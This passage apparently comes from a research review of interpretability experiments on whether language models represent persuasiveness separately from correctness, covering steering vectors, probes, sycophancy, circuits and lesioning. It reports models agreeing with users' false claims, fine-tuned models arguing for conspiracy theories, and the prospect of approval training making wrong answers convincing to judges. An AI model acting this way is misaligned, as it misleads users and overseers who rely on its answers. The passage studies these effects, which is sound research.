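No published experiment seems to have intervened on persuasiveness and then on correctness in the same model, measuring both each time. The table ranks the indirect evidence, starting with the closest to such an experiment.

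| What researchers changed | Did they measure persuasiveness? | Did they measure correctness? | Did they test both directions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A persuasive or confident manner | Only as a model's rating of style | Yes | No |
| Stated confidence | No, but confidence helps to convince people | Yes | No |
| Agreement with users who are right or wrong | No | Yes, for the user's claim | Yes |
| Assertiveness, or attempts to persuade | No | No | No |
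| Two kinds of sycophancy or of language skill | No | Only on some tasks | Yes |

For the first row, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. Auto Steer generates examples with and without a requested behavior, finds features that distinguish them, and changes those features while the model runs. The researchers steered two Llama models towards 14 behaviors, including being persuasive, being authoritative and confident, and being misleading, while the models answered 171 multiple-choice exam questions.

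Steering lowered average accuracy across all the behaviors from 64% to 46% in the model with 8 billion weights and from 86% to 73% in the one with 70 billion. Asking for the behavior in the prompt instead did not lower accuracy. But steering the smaller model towards persuasiveness lowered its accuracy only to 61%, and with so few questions that drop could easily be due to chance. Steering it towards an educational style lowered its accuracy to 25%, about what guessing would give.

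Sprejer and colleagues list "persuasive" among the behaviors that steering hardly changed, so their results can't show whether making answers more persuasive would make them less correct. The results therefore don't establish that persuasiveness is unusually independent of correctness. They also had a model rate persuasiveness, with two points for a clear and logical argument, two for appealing to the audience and one for confidence, and they didn't measure whether readers came to believe the answers.

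The average loss of accuracy may mostly reflect general damage to the model's answers. In the smaller model, coherence fell from 4.6 to 2.2 on a five-point scale, and the least coherent answers were right 30–35% of the time, compared with 70–90% for the most coherent. Sprejer and colleagues used only the tool's default strength, so a weaker setting might have changed the style without making the text less coherent. They also didn't run the reverse test, which would change the model's correctness and measure how convincing its answers are.

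### Stated confidence and accuracy

People believe answers more when they are worded more confidently, so the link between stated confidence and accuracy is the next-best evidence. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained two probes on Qwen2.5-7B. One predicted how often the model would get a question right over 50 attempts, and the other predicted the confidence it would state. On new questions, the first probe explained 55% of the variation and the second explained 85%. The cosine between their directions was below 0.04 in every layer. Comparing single directions can miss shared structure, so they also compared sets of ten directions for each property. The average angle between the sets was 76–80 degrees, compared with 79 for random sets.

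Steering along a separately computed confidence vector changed how confident the models said they were. On mathematics problems, it moved Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence between 18% and 86%. In these runs, the model only rated its chance of solving each problem and didn't try to solve it, so they don't show whether steering would make its answers less accurate.

When a model had to state its confidence and solve the problem in the same reply, its confidence and accuracy were no longer independent. The more Miao and Ungar changed its stated confidence, the less accurate its solutions became. Vectors for confidence and accuracy, each computed as a difference between averages, had a cosine as low as −0.63 under this prompt and as high as +0.26 when the model only rated itself. The two could look orthogonal, slightly aligned or opposed, depending on the prompt and the method.

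Most persuasion resembles the combined task, because a model usually has to work out an answer and present it in one output. Miao and Ungar avoid the interference by having the model solve the problem in one run and state its confidence in another, and they use the accuracy probe to set the steering strength. The researchers, not the network, separate the two jobs, as in Kim and Lee's setup with a solver and a translator.

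### Agreeing with people who are right and people who are wrong

A model can agree with a user who is right or with one who is wrong. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) asked whether these two kinds of agreement have separate directions. They used arithmetic and simple facts, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so ignorance couldn't explain its agreement with false claims. They computed one vector for agreement with false claims, one for agreement with true claims and one for flattery.

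In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the vectors for true and false agreement had a cosine of about 0.99, and the network seemed to represent only whether it was agreeing. By layer 25, the cosine had fallen to about 0.07, though it rose somewhat after layer 30. The flattery vector stayed nearly orthogonal to both throughout. Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that this geometry alone doesn't show independence, so they also steered the model. Adding the vector for false agreement made the model agree with more false claims and barely affected its agreement with true ones. Subtracting the vector for true agreement mainly reduced its agreement with true claims. They found similar results in two smaller models.

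The starting rates weaken this apparent double dissociation. Before steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so a single direction for agreement in general could produce the same pattern. Adding it could raise only false agreement, since true agreement was already at its maximum. Subtracting it could lower only true agreement, since false agreement was already near zero. The low cosine in the later layers is better evidence for two directions, together with the finding that steering still worked after the researchers removed whatever each vector shared with the others.

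A vector meant to reduce sycophancy can reduce agreement in general. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), such a vector reduced agreement with both sides of contested questions, by 92% and 75%. It also reduced agreement with plainly true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 20%. Agreement with plainly false statements couldn't fall, because the model already almost never agreed with them. If the test had measured only agreement with opinions, the vector would have looked successful.

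Other vectors may be more selective. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) describes vectors for personas such as a skeptic and a judge. These vectors made a Qwen model less sycophantic, and it still answered correctly on all 16 factual claims tested. But with only 16 claims, a model that got 17% of such claims wrong would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score.

### Two kinds of sycophancy in two models

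Baez and colleagues applied the full procedure to two kinds of sycophancy. In the factual conversations, a user makes a false claim, the assistant corrects it, and the user pushes back. In the opinion conversations, the user states a strong opinion, the assistant stays neutral, and the user also pushes back. They kept 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations of each kind, with matching average lengths so that a vector couldn't just track length. They then steered each kind of sycophancy with both vectors. The table shows the change in Llama-3.1-8B's rate of sycophancy, in percentage points, as they varied the steering strength.

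| | Factual sycophancy | Opinion sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Factual vector | 22 | 19 |
| Opinion vector | 11 | 59 |

The factual vector has the larger effect on factual sycophancy and the opinion vector on opinion sycophancy. A single tendency to give in can't easily explain this, because the stronger vector should then move both kinds further. But in a clean double dissociation, each vector would have almost no effect on the other kind, and the factual vector moved both kinds almost equally. The opinion vector's effect on factual sycophancy is the smallest of the four and also the least certain, because factual sycophancy didn't change steadily as the researchers turned up the vector.

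In Llama, the two vectors were nearly orthogonal (cosine −0.11), yet each still affected the other's kind of sycophancy. In Gemma-3-12B, the cosine was 0.84, and each vector changed the rate of each kind of sycophancy by 63–82 points. The steering and probe results therefore show the same difference between the two models. If the separability of persuasiveness and correctness also varies between models, a result from one model can't establish whether they are separable in others.

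Baez and colleagues could reduce opinion sycophancy in Llama only to 14% with one combined vector before too many replies became unclassifiable. With two vectors adjusted separately, they reduced it to 7%.

### Features for persuasion and assertiveness

Some experiments examine only persuasiveness. Tsujimura and Tagade (2025), in *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion weights to predict how assertive people would rate a text. They classed 25 of 645 texts as highly assertive, and the model's activations for these formed two clusters. Using summaries by ChatGPT, they labeled one cluster emotional and the other logical. Removing the emotional vector made predictions worse for many texts, including most of the less assertive ones, while removing the logical vector mainly affected the logical cluster.

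This suggests that a network doesn't have to represent everything that sounds persuasive in one place. But with only 25 texts, a few unusual ones could determine the clusters, and the researchers named the clusters after seeing them. The model also rated texts rather than writing them, and it might use quite different features when it writes an argument. The experiment didn't consider whether the texts were true.

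In *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-7B wrote its own replies to a simulated user who doubted a claim, and an evaluating model checked whether Qwen tried to argue for the claim without being asked to. Chang and colleagues steered Qwen with vectors for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas, and with a vector computed from 36 pairs of replies, each with one reply that attempted persuasion and one that didn't. None of the vectors reliably increased persuasion attempts, whether applied to single layers or to all of them. For conspiracy theories, the largest increase they report in the rate of attempts from steering a single layer was from 24% to 28%.

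Fine-tuning had much larger effects. After the researchers trained the model on harmless arguments, with deliberately deceptive ones removed, it tried to argue for conspiracy theories 59% of the time, up from 23%. Training on replies from an evil persona raised that rate to 70% and cut the rate for harmless true claims from 91% to 6%. The model trained on the evil persona must still have distinguished true claims from conspiracy theories in some way, because its behavior changed in opposite directions for the two. This resembles the imagined switching network, where the main change is which side the model argues for. However, Chang and colleagues measured only how often the model tried to persuade, so its arguments may not have become more convincing.

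The vectors could have failed even if persuasion is separable from everything else in the network, because a vector can fail when its examples don't share a direction. If persuasion consists of ten techniques whose vectors are mutually orthogonal and equal in length, the average of those vectors has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, with each one. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked best when the examples shared a direction and when the activations with and without the behavior overlapped little. Across all 36 behaviors, steering pushed about a third of the test examples the wrong way, with a range of 3% to 50% for individual behaviors. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) confirms the link between separation and steering across several families of models. Fine-tuning can also change weights throughout the network, and adding a single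 vector can't reproduce those changes.

Probes have been better at finding persuasion, at least in text that a model reads. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes on a small Llama model's activations as it read conversations that other models had written. The probes could often detect whether a persuasion attempt had succeeded, including in conversations where one person asked another to give to charity. They worked best around the middle of the charity conversations, when people usually say whether they will donate. But after one person had firmly refused, the probe's estimate of success rose again when the conversation ended with "Have a nice day!", so the probe may partly have tracked friendliness. Jaipersaud and colleagues didn't intervene on the activations, so we don't know whether a model uses this information to persuade anyone.

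*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) provides causal evidence for the judge's side. It traces how a persuasive passage makes a model switch from a right multiple-choice answer to a wrong one. Attention heads in early layers respond to persuasive keywords and change a one-dimensional feature of the answer options. A few heads in the middle layers then attend to the wrong option and copy it. Changing only these middle heads made the model harder to persuade. Such a change might help when the judge is a model, but the paper doesn't show how a persuading model produces such a passage.

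### Circuits that overlap and circuits that do each other's work

Vectors show where a behavior can be changed, but they don't identify all the parts that produce it. Hanna and colleagues looked for the whole circuits behind two groups of language skills. Formal skills concern the form of language, such as continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". Functional skills draw on knowledge or reasoning, such as naming the capital of France.

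A circuit here is a small set of connections between a network's components that can do a task almost on its own. Hanna and colleagues gave a model an ordinary input and replaced the activity on every connection outside the circuit with activity from an altered input, such as one beginning "The key on the cabinet". For each of ten main tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion weights, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 85% of the model's performance. These circuits contained on average 0.7% to 3% of a model's connections.

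They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that at least one of them contains. The median overlap between a formal and a functional circuit was 0.11. But two different functional circuits also had a median overlap of 0.11, and two formal ones only 0.15, so the low overlap between the groups doesn't show that they are separate. Even the circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, which are almost the same task, overlapped by just 0.43. Circuits can also be closely related despite a low overlap. Two random circuits that each contained 2% of the connections would overlap by about 0.01, so 0.11 is far above chance. And if a circuit with 0.7% of the connections lay entirely within one with 3%, the overlap would still be only about 0.23.

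Hanna and colleagues then tested how well each circuit could perform the other tasks. On a scale where 0 is no performance and 1 is the full model's, the median score was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 and 0.05 between the groups. All these scores are low, but the formal tasks formed their own cluster, and the split was clearer when the researchers built circuits from neurons instead of connections. So circuits that share few connections can still perform some of each other's tasks. This is consistent with what Han and colleagues found, that ablating language neurons mostly spares reasoning, but it shows that formal skills don't share one compact circuit.

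A low overlap between a persuasion circuit and a correctness circuit would therefore be weak evidence on its own that the network separates the two. Researchers would have to compare it with the overlap between two persuasion tasks, such as defending an answer in physics and one in history. They should also keep only the persuasion circuit active and test whether the network can still answer questions correctly. But their circuits would need to cover long, free-form arguments, whereas Hanna and colleagues studied tasks that a model completes with a word or so.

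### Different deficits from shared parts

The difference between two aphasias, language disorders caused by brain damage, loosely resembles the split between form and content. People with Broca's aphasia speak in effortful fragments, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to produce both in 11 language models by disabling, or "lesioning", attention heads.

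They first trained a classifier on transcripts in which people with and without aphasia retold Cinderella or explained how to make a sandwich, and also taught it to recognize ordinary machine gibberish. They then disabled a model's heads one at a time and ranked them by how much the resulting story resembled a chosen type of speech, such as that of Broca's aphasia. They disabled the top-ranked heads together, adding more until the classifier gave that type a probability above 50%, and finally restored every head they could without losing the label. This produced the intended type of speech in 54 of 66 attempts.

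The lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia overlapped heavily, even though the two deficits sound very different. For the same model and task, the two lesions shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller one. Overall, they shared three times as many heads as chance would predict. If disabling a head made a story more like one type of aphasia, it usually made it more like the other too, with a median rank correlation of 0.93.

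The specific deficits also did not carry over to new prompts. The lesioned models had more trouble with language in general, but their answers to other prompts showed the intended type of deficit in only 1 of 184 cases. The search had apparently found sets of heads that, when lesioned, happened to produce the intended deficit on one prompt. A search for heads that make an argument less convincing when lesioned could go wrong in the same way, particularly if it used one question and one judge.

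The random controls also showed that undoing a deficit by removing a direction is weak evidence that the direction was responsible. Removing the direction associated with a lesion undid the deficit in 53 of 54 cases, but removing a random direction did so in 50 or 51. Nearly any disturbance moved the answer away from the intended type, mostly into gibberish rather than normal speech.

Steering was more specific than lesioning, even though the two steering vectors had a median cosine of 0.79–0.90. On new prompts, at least one of two experts heard Broca's aphasia in 44 of the 76 answers steered towards it, and Wernicke's in 9. In the 77 answers steered towards Wernicke's, they heard that type in 44 and Broca's in 13. After the researchers removed the part common to all aphasic speech, the rest of the Wernicke vector was enough to produce the Wernicke label in all 22 combinations of model and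 task, while the whole vector was enough in 12. The two types share most of their direction and many of their heads, but researchers can still steer towards one or the other to some extent.

### Whether training would use a separate part

If researchers found a direction that makes wrong answers more convincing without changing accuracy, and it passed every control, they would have shown that such a change is possible inside the network. Training on approval might still not make that change, because it adjusts the weights in whatever way raises the reward. The easiest way might be to improve the reasoning if the judge checks answers carefully, while with a careless judge, training might make wrong answers convincing in a way that the researchers' vector doesn't capture. Training and adding a vector can have very different effects. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, fine-tuning greatly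 changed a behavior that none of their vectors could reliably move.

A direction can at least survive further training. Miao and Ungar computed confidence vectors from models that had only learned to predict text, then used them to steer versions of those models later trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained Llama's stated confidence averaged 88% before steering, and subtracting the vector from the earlier model lowered it to as little as 11%. The network had therefore kept the direction, or something close to it. But the experiment doesn't show that training made the model so confident by pushing its activations along that direction.

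Researchers could test this by comparing a model before and after training on approval. They would find the persuasiveness direction in the earlier version and measure how far training moved the activations along it. Then they would cancel that shift in the later version and see whether judges stopped accepting the extra wrong answers while accuracy stayed the same. As a control, they would cancel an equally large shift in a random direction. If the extra acceptance disappeared only when they canceled the persuasiveness shift, training probably used the separate persuasiveness direction. If it remained, the network had learned to convince the judges in some other way.
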